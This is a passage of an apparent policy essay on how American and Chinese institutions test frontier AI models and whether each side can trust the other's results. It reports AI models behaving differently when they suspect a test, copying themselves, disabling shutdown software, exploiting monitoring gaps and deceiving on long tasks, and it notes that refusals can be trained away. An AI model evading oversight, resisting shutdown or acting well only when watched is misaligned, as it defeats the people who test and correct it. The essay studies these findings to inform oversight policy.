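American companies' voluntary promises have also been unreliable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three companies had not yet given the British institute the agreed access to unreleased models. By July 2026 the leading American companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The index also noted that the updates came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they were not purely voluntary.

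Chinese readers should therefore give the commitments American companies signed in Seoul about as little weight as Americans give the ones Chinese companies signed in Beijing. American companies deserve more credit than Chinese ones for what they have done since, because they publish far more evaluation results and let government testers examine some models before release. But most of those results concern closed models, so Chinese laboratories can check few of them.

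## China's frontier-risk frameworks and the tests run under them

Chinese AI companies publish few safety results, but other Chinese institutions test the companies' models and publish reports in English. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs the best-known of these tests. It judges the results under its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The first version came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to open-weight models in November 2026. Concordia AI wrote this adaptation with Zhipu, a company that its rules would cover.

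### Yellow lines and red lines

The framework has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, reduces it if not, and assigns people to oversee the process. Red lines are outcomes the framework treats as unacceptable, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop. In an invented example, the red line might be a model that lets a novice shut down a city's electricity, and the yellow line might be a model that can complete most of an attack on a simulated power company.

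To decide which side of a line a model is on, testers consider its test scores along with where people will use it (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), and which abilities that harm would require (the enabling capability). A model with some skill at hacking might stay below the yellow line if only a few vetted companies can use it, but might cross the line if anyone can download it.

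| Zone | Model behind a company's own service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard precautions | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Deploy with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, or limit access |
| Red | Restrict deployment and development | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

Under version 2.0, a developer can manage a yellow-zone model by checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring how customers use it. None of these controls work once people run the model on their own computers. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a lower level of ability as dangerous in open-weight models. They also want developers to retrain these models for harmful tasks before release and measure how well they perform, to test what an attacker could turn them into.

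This rule is demanding because refusals are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which leading methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer therefore can't rely on these methods to make a dangerous model safe to release. It would have to keep the hazardous material out of the training data, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or withhold the weights.

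The document is more lenient about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get. Models more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance, and many Chinese open-weight models would qualify for this lighter treatment. But criminals can't easily get the full abilities of the closed American models, because those have safeguards. Someone who can't persuade Claude to write malware may gain a lot from an open-weight model that is somewhat worse at it, and that gain should count as marginal risk under the document's own definition.

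Small risks also add up over successive releases, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. If each of ten releases had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of enabling a serious attack, each might look acceptable, but the chance of at least one such attack would be about 18%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and adjust the threshold.

Tse and colleagues present Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they do not give the model's zone.

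### What the laboratory's tests found

The laboratory's first round of tests covered 18 models from American and Chinese developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Xiaoyang Chen, Chaochao Lu and colleagues, reports the results for seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

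No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were also in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at influencing people. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and thought it needed more detailed work before it could claim more.

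The second report, published in February 2026, has the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It added harder hacking scenarios and tested how well one model could persuade another. For uncontrolled AI research, it examined agents that expand their own memory and tools, and whose behavior may get worse as they do so. For example, an agent might save a careless shortcut as a tool and reuse it in every later task. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce these risks.

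The second round covered only five areas and did not include collusion or biological and chemical risks. Leaving out biological and chemical risks is unfortunate, because the first round's results were least reassuring there, and because those are the risks on which an American official would most want to know what Chinese testers had found.

Researchers at the laboratory had meanwhile built PACEbench (2025), a hacking benchmark whose tasks range from single flaws to chains of flaws and targets with active defences. The British and American network simulations for Kimi K3 did not include active defences. None of the seven models tested on PACEbench got past them. That result is more than a year old and predates Mythos, but the design would still be useful to testers elsewhere.

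Chinese testers do not always agree with each other. In December 2024, before the laboratory's first round, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed a red line for self-replication. They had given each model control of a computer, told it to make a working copy of itself, and counted success as crossing the line. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 50%. Seven months later the laboratory placed most models in the green zone for the same risk.

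The two teams used different tests and different risk thresholds, so their measurements could both be right. Copying itself onto a machine that the experimenters provided shows that a model has a real ability, but spreading across the internet against its owner's wishes would require much more. For an American reader, the task and the success rate are more useful evidence than the colour of the zone, which reflects the testers' opinion about risk.

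Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks AI risk over time. According to headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse had improved by May 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the newsletter reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so a change in method could explain some of the rise. An increase in risk is still plausible, because UK AISI was finding the same rapid improvement in models' hacking ability.

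### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, could make any of these results too reassuring. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models show signs of it. Chow reports that the laboratory tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with a test that Anthropic designed. The test puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation, and records what it does.

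Kimi K2.6 showed such signs in 60% of test runs, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk by the laboratory's founder, Clement Neo. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. A summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, adds 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment.

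To see how much this could matter, suppose that three models each misbehave in 8% of test runs (an invented figure). Assume also that a model which suspects a test always behaves well, and that it would misbehave equally often in all other situations. If *a* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is

true rate = observed rate / (1 − *a*)

In the worst case, the true rate would be about 10% for a model with DeepSeek V4 Pro's awareness of 17%, 20% for one with Kimi K2.6's 60%, and 40% for one with Claude's 80%. If Knecht and colleagues are right that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour, the true rate would be close to 8% for all three. The uncertainty is greatest for Claude, the American model, so a Chinese reader who worries about evaluation awareness has more reason to doubt good results for Claude than an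 American reader has to doubt good results for DeepSeek.

A later Chinese test suggests that the wording of a task strongly affects how often models show awareness of being evaluated. In October 2026 Fangcun Yueqian (方寸跃迁), an independent AI safety group in China, published an evaluation that included the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 凤凰网's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reports that models showed this awareness 77 to 95% of the time when the conflict between safety and the task was obvious, and 25 to 67% of the time when the testers presented the task as ordinary engineering or research. The same article reports that Apollo Research found suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 27.7% for the previous model.

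These percentages come from different tests, so they shouldn't go in one ranking. They also depend mostly on what a model writes, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. But Fangcun Yueqian's comparison offers a practical remedy, because any tester can rewrite an obvious test as routine work and see whether the model behaves worse.

The group found that DeepSeek's new model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it and exploit gaps in its monitoring, and it followed instructions to deceive when a task ran long. This is the kind of behaviour that American safety researchers worry about most, and a Chinese organisation was reporting it in a model from one of China's most admired AI companies.

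### The government's framework

The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued the first version in 2024. It released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. Both bodies that released the document come under the regulator (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

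Version 2.0 covers both ordinary problems, such as biased answers and leaked data, and extreme risks. It warns that models learn theory relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists could use them to get around existing controls on that knowledge. It also considers loss of control, in which AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The new version introduced principles for grading risks by severity. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the change from version 1.0 as a move from a static list of risks to managing AI throughout its life cycle.

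TC260 replaced it with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a research academy, a technical centre of the internet regulator and several companies among the contributors. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI is starting to improve itself, and raises the question of whether its development could move beyond human foresight and control. The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

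None of this is law. On Chinese state television, the law professor Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can still measure companies against when supervising them, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator did not hurry to make new binding rules and kept its influence through yearly updates to the framework. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the framework may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to follow it, but can ignore parts of it without breaking the law.

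Officials describe a testing system that is still incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the experts behind the framework describes a combination of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, says in the same report that China urgently needs regular expert tests to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. He has no obvious reason to invent the problem, so his statement supports American doubts about how thoroughly China tests its models.

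Chinese institutions also differ on how urgent loss of control is. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. But according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. An American official who wanted to start with a shared concern would probably do better to raise hacking than loss of control.

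### How Americans use this work

American specialists read the Chinese documents mainly to learn what people in China think. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a test was accurate. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called version 2.0 of the government's framework a useful "datapoint" on what China's AI policy community thinks. Before the May 2026 summit, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the National Security Council, and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie discussed Beijing's view of AI risk in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a Californian research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects Chinese official statements in support of international rules.

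Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in the newsletter *Import AI* how similar the concerns in the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 report were to Western ones. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave feedback on the open-weight framework, and the American organisation FAR.AI helped host a workshop for it in Shanghai. According to a Tsinghua University page, international AI safety institutions have adopted the July 2025 report by Chen and colleagues, but the page does not name any.

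American testers tend to run their own tests on Chinese models instead of relying on Chinese results. CAISI did so with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. Anthropic (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its summer simulations of misbehaving agents, alongside models from four American developers. This isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, since a laboratory will usually want to use its own tools for its own comparisons when the weights are available.

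Testing methods spread more readily from the United States to China. Fangcun Yueqian used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Tse and colleagues rely heavily on Western research, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic, and recommend the method OpenAI used to estimate the worst case for its own open-weight model. Because testers in both countries use some of the same tests, they could compare results more easily than their governments' statements suggest.

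### Whether Americans are right to give it little weight

The laboratory writes its technical reports in English, and TC260 published version 3.0 in both Chinese and English, so language is not a good reason to neglect these main documents. It is more of a barrier for the officials' interviews and many smaller evaluations, which appear only in Chinese.

Limited access is a better reason to doubt Chinese results, at least those on American models. Chinese testers generally have to use the public versions of closed American models, with refusals and filters in place, whereas CAISI often gets versions without them. If a model refuses a hacking task, the Chinese tester records a failure even though the model may be able to do the task. Americans should therefore treat a Chinese capability score for Claude or GPT as a loose lower bound. This objection does not apply to Chinese open-weight models,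 because both sides have the same weights.

Many Americans also doubt that Chinese rules bind anyone, and they have grounds to, because Chinese companies publish few safety results. Weak rules are a reason to doubt that a company will act on a finding, but they don't affect whether the finding is correct. If the rules are as weak as these Americans think, independent tests become more valuable to them, because the tests may be their only warning that a dangerous model is coming.

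The remaining suspicion is that a state-backed laboratory will protect Chinese companies, in which case its reassuring findings deserve little weight. But a report of danger is more persuasive when the tester has a reason to hide it. In the first section's invented example, such a report raised the reader's estimate to 88%. Americans who distrust the laboratory should therefore take particular notice when it puts a Chinese model in the yellow zone. If they ignore all Chinese tests, they discard these persuasive results along with the unpersuasive ones.

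The laboratory reported that no model from either country crossed a red line in its first round of tests. That round also does not look much like propaganda, because a laboratory that wanted to make American models look dangerous could have reported that one of them had crossed a line.

Some Chinese testers have reasons both to report danger and to hide it. Concordia AI exists to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and Fangcun Yueqian presumably attracts more interest in its evaluations when people worry about safety, but both work in a country whose government wants its AI companies to succeed. An adverse finding from either should therefore probably raise a reader's estimate to somewhere between the 27% for a tester with a reason to find danger and the 88% for one with a reason to hide it. Singer and colleagues show how closely China's safety researchers are connected to the state, but a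 reader cannot infer from a connection alone which way a result is biased.

CAISI could begin checking Fangcun Yueqian's reliability by repeating the test in which the group reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could disable shutdown software. The model's weights are public, so CAISI wouldn't have to ask anyone in China for access to it, but the group would have to share its task descriptions. If the result held up, CAISI would have better evidence about the model and a first indication of how often the group's warnings are right. After a dozen such checks, American readers could judge Chinese testers by a measured error rate and rely much less on guesswork.

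## Classified testing of American models

CAISI can check Chinese testers' results by repeating the tests they publish. Chinese laboratories can't repeat many of the American government's tests of the newest American models, because those tests are secret. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking ability.

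### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and CISA defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

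The same bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

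Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not provide for sharing them with the public or other governments, but it does not forbid this. It prohibits using the testing section to create a compulsory licence.

A month earlier, on 5 May, CAISI had announced its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover pre-deployment testing and other research, according to NIST. Within a week the Commerce Department had taken down the page announcing them, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since Asia Society later listed all three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as having arrangements with CAISI.

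### What the government has done since

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The administration has not published the framework.

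According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Because the framework excludes open models, secret testing will apply only to models that Chinese laboratories cannot download and test themselves.

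| Item | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|
| Test tasks | Nothing, because the process is classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing, unless officials share it with a developer or researcher |
| Result for a particular model | No provision for publication |
| Voluntary framework | Leaked details only, although the order does not classify it |
| Trusted partners | No published list or criteria |

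*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration has also refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore know that the rules exist and that companies have accepted them, but have little evidence of how the tests work in practice.

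### Why the results are secret

Attackers can learn from test material. A task in which a model must break into a water company's control system may identify the software and the flaw, and a record of a successful attempt is close to a set of instructions. Nuclear and biological tests have a similar problem, because the questions testers consider most sensitive indicate which steps in building a weapon are hardest.

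An intelligence agency's tests can also reveal its interests. Suppose the NSA's benchmark included 50 unrepaired flaws in a foreign company's telephone equipment. If the NSA published the tasks, the company would learn what to repair, and its government would learn where the NSA had been looking. Asia Society notes that even the threshold might reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations.

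Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Competitors can learn from an unreleased model's score how far its developer has progressed, and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities may reveal how it works. Without promises of confidentiality, companies might refuse to take part in voluntary testing.

These are good reasons to hide test tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the result alone, especially once the model is on sale or its flaws are fixed. They don't explain why the voluntary framework is unpublished, since it contains rules rather than test questions. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

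### What a foreign reader can infer

If the NSA announced that a new American model was below its threshold, a reader in Beijing would not know where the threshold was, what the tasks were or how hard the testers had tried. China accuses the NSA of hacking it, so the reader would probably suspect the agency of hiding a capability it wanted to use. In the first section's invented example, an all-clear from a tester with a reason to hide danger lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 15%, while an all-clear from a neutral tester lowers it to 3%.

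Silence about a model is harder to interpret, because the model may have passed, failed or never been tested. Suppose that 25 of every 100 closed models are above the threshold. If the government tested all 100 and named each one below the threshold, every unnamed model would be above it. If it tested only 60, it would name 45 and leave 55 unnamed. Those 55 would include 15 that tested above the threshold and 10 untested models that were also above it, so the chance that an unnamed model was above it would be 25 in 55, or about 45%. If the government named no models, the chance would stay at 25%.

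Ronald Dye analysed the same problem for companies in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Investors can't assume the worst of a silent company if it may have had nothing to report, so companies with bad news can stay silent and pass for companies with nothing to report.

Publishing only some test results can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. If an agency tested ten American models and ten Chinese ones, found four dangerous models in each group and published only the Chinese reports, readers would not learn that the American models were dangerous just as often.

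CAISI's recent record gives some reason for that suspicion. In June 2026 officials told the agency to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. NIST's list of updates includes later assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, went too far in describing the agency as having stopped publishing its research. But all three models are Chinese, and the list has no assessment of an American model from the same period. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the agency had published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, conducted jointly with the British institute.

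One innocent explanation is that a report on a model with public weights reveals fewer trade secrets, and attackers already have the model. But CAISI's American supporters sometimes give another reason for publishing. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, contains a letter asking the White House to allow publication where possible. Budd valued open research for its own sake, but he also praised CAISI's DeepSeek reports for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". A Chinese official could quote that letter as evidence that the reports serve a commercial purpose.

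A foreign reader can infer little from the secret nuclear tests of Anthropic's models. Asia Society names the testers, the developer and the subject of the tests but gives no results. The nuclear security agency and Anthropic have also jointly developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests. The classifiers don't show how much the models could help someone make a weapon, because a cautious developer might build them before any model was dangerous. A reader in Beijing might still take them as a sign that the tests had found something worrying.

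### Unpublished reviews in China

China also reviews models out of public view. The internet regulator requires security assessments from developers of foundation models, and its filing system is the main route to approval for generative AI services, according to Asia Society. The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the assessments behind them.

Under a 2024 standard from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They should also show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable and that it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. An American who sees a service on the list can infer that its developer probably reported meeting thresholds like these. The standard mostly concerns political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content, so approval is poor evidence about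 hacking or weapons risks.

Chinese law discourages officials from saying more. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Because these categories are so broad, an official unsure whether a test result is secret has good reason to withhold it. China's 2021 rules on software flaws also forbid anyone to give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model had found such flaws could not lawfully send them to CAISI as proof.

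Chinese secrecy currently hinders foreign readers less than American secrecy does, because American testers can run their own tests on an open-weight model if Beijing withholds its review. They will be able to do this less often if more Chinese developers follow MiniMax in keeping their most dangerous versions private.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society finds that in both countries, the specialists who understand a test usually can't commit their governments to act on it, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Secrecy matters more because of this gap. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it relies on voluntary agreements and can't block a release. In November it also had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The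 NSA has the authority to designate a model and is highly skilled in hacking, but it has less experience judging how models behave.

In China, by contrast, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT can test models, while the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the security services have the power to make or enforce rules. No Chinese body combines specialised testing of frontier risks with authority over all the fields involved. Asia Society also sees little sign that Chinese testers have the links with security agencies needed to examine models under classified conditions.

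A government can therefore remain unconvinced by a test result even when its own experts believe it. An American scientist might convince a colleague in Shanghai that a score was sound, but the colleague would still have to persuade a regulator who could not judge the method. Asia Society argues that weak institutions may be a more immediate obstacle to cooperation than mistrust. Classified testing makes these obstacles hard to separate. Washington could strengthen its institutions by moving CAISI's experts closer to the NSA, but Beijing would then have even less chance to check their work.

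The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so there is no outside expert to catch mistakes. The article proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. That would give American companies and legislators more reason to believe the results, but it would do less to persuade readers in Beijing, since the centres work under contract to the American military.

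### What governments can share

A government could disclose the model and version it tested, the date of the test, whether the safeguards were off, and the number of attempts and successes, all without publishing an attack. The British institute published such figures for Mythos while withholding details that would help an attacker. Officials could release more after a fixed delay, once companies had repaired the flaws. Governments might eventually also use methods that prove a result without revealing the test.

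Some American bodies already share work from sensitive fields. According to Asia Society, other developers are getting the method behind the nuclear classifiers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the American company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI, now called CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. CAISSI is also inviting public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. These disclosures help other testers design tests, but they don't show how any American model performed.

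Allies can share information without publishing it. The United States and Britain have exchanged signals intelligence under an agreement since 1946, with cleared staff on both sides and rules against passing material on without permission. A cleared British specialist could in principle read the NSA's test tasks and look for errors, but it is unclear whether the new framework allows this. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to its questions. Conner also lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

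UK AISI has access to American models through its own voluntary arrangements with the companies, and it has published unfavourable findings about those models. If the framework ended that access, readers everywhere, including in Beijing, would lose one of the few public checks on closed American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the order and that June's export controls as part of a shift in which decisions about access move from open politics into national security.

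Rivals can still exchange warnings, but usually without the evidence behind them. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack on a large gathering. On 19 March President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow. The warning was correct, but the United States could not have shown Russia all the intelligence behind it without risking its sources.

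## Separate testing networks and the 2026 US–China dialogue

Governments that trust each other can exchange more than bare warnings. Since November 2024, the United States and nine partners have belonged to a network that compares ways of testing AI models. China is not a member, but it has built its own channels abroad and began an official AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026.

### The network without China

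The network started at a meeting in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

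In the network's first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. They found that seemingly small differences in method and in how each institute hosted the model could affect the results.

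How a laboratory hosts Llama 3.1 405B can affect its test results because the full model is too large for a typical server. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a typical server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640. Meta therefore also released a version that fits on one server, with many of the parameters rounded to one byte. Rounding slightly changes the model's calculations, so it may choose a different word early in an answer and reach a different conclusion. Two laboratories can both honestly report that they tested Llama 3.1 405B even if they ran slightly different versions.

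Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how the participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both human reviewers and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the language-model grader both varied by language and type of harm.

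An unreliable grader can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives ten harmful answers to 100 prompts in English and ten to the same prompts in Farsi. If the grader catches all ten in English but only five in Farsi, the model will appear to give half as many harmful answers in Farsi.

| Joint exercise | Led by | Models | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts, several languages |
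| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Open and closed models | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |

The third exercise used public benchmarks for agents. Participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best. This was sensible because an agent's score depends heavily on how testers elicit its capabilities.

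The reports on the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not among them. Membership of the network therefore doesn't show that the United States takes part in all its tests, let alone that it accepts the results.

These exercises are most useful to a rival for showing how much testers can disagree without anyone cheating. If three friendly institutes can get different results from the same model, an American and a Chinese laboratory should expect at least as much variation, so a difference of a few points would be poor evidence of bad faith. A Shanghai laboratory could also download the models from the first two exercises and, if it had the prompts and settings, compare its own results.

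Keeping China out of the meetings where members agree on methods makes those methods harder for Chinese testers to trust, because people find it easier to trust a method they helped to choose. But members might say less about weak safeguards if a rival were listening.

### China's channels abroad

CnAISDA, the Chinese safety association, gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. The association can bring Chinese scientists to a meeting, but it can't commit the ministries that would have to act on a finding. Its members answer to different parts of the state.

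China has larger ambitions for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinating rules and technical standards. Xi Jinping also raised common rules and standards in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Common standards could eventually make test results easier to compare. But a country can join such an organisation for computing power and engineer training without having any view on whether a particular model is dangerous.

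Chinese officials often object to groups that leave China out. When asked on 16 November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service. A Chinese official could easily make the same complaint about the measurement network, though Mao was not talking about testing.

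### Shared texts and the people behind them

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a common account of the evidence. Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated experts to its advisory panel. China's nominee for the first full edition, in January 2025, was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers.

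China also backed the 2026 edition. American companies produced much of the evidence it summarizes, but the United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. The refusal doesn't show that American officials disputed the measurements, because a government may also decline to endorse a document that other countries could use to argue for regulation.

The report reviews published research and includes no new tests. It can therefore help officials in both countries agree on what a term means or which findings are well established, but it can't settle a dispute about a model released last week.

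Scientists from both countries also meet unofficially. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have brought Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Yao, Zhang and other Chinese researchers. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including one that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. To tell whether a model had crossed such a line, the two governments would need tests that both trusted.

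The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a separate dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, helped start it. Singapore's AI safety institute is perhaps the most usefully placed institution, because it leads joint tests inside the American-founded network and Singapore hosted the meeting that produced the 2025 Singapore Consensus, to which Chinese scientists contributed. Concordia AI connects Chinese laboratories with foreign researchers.

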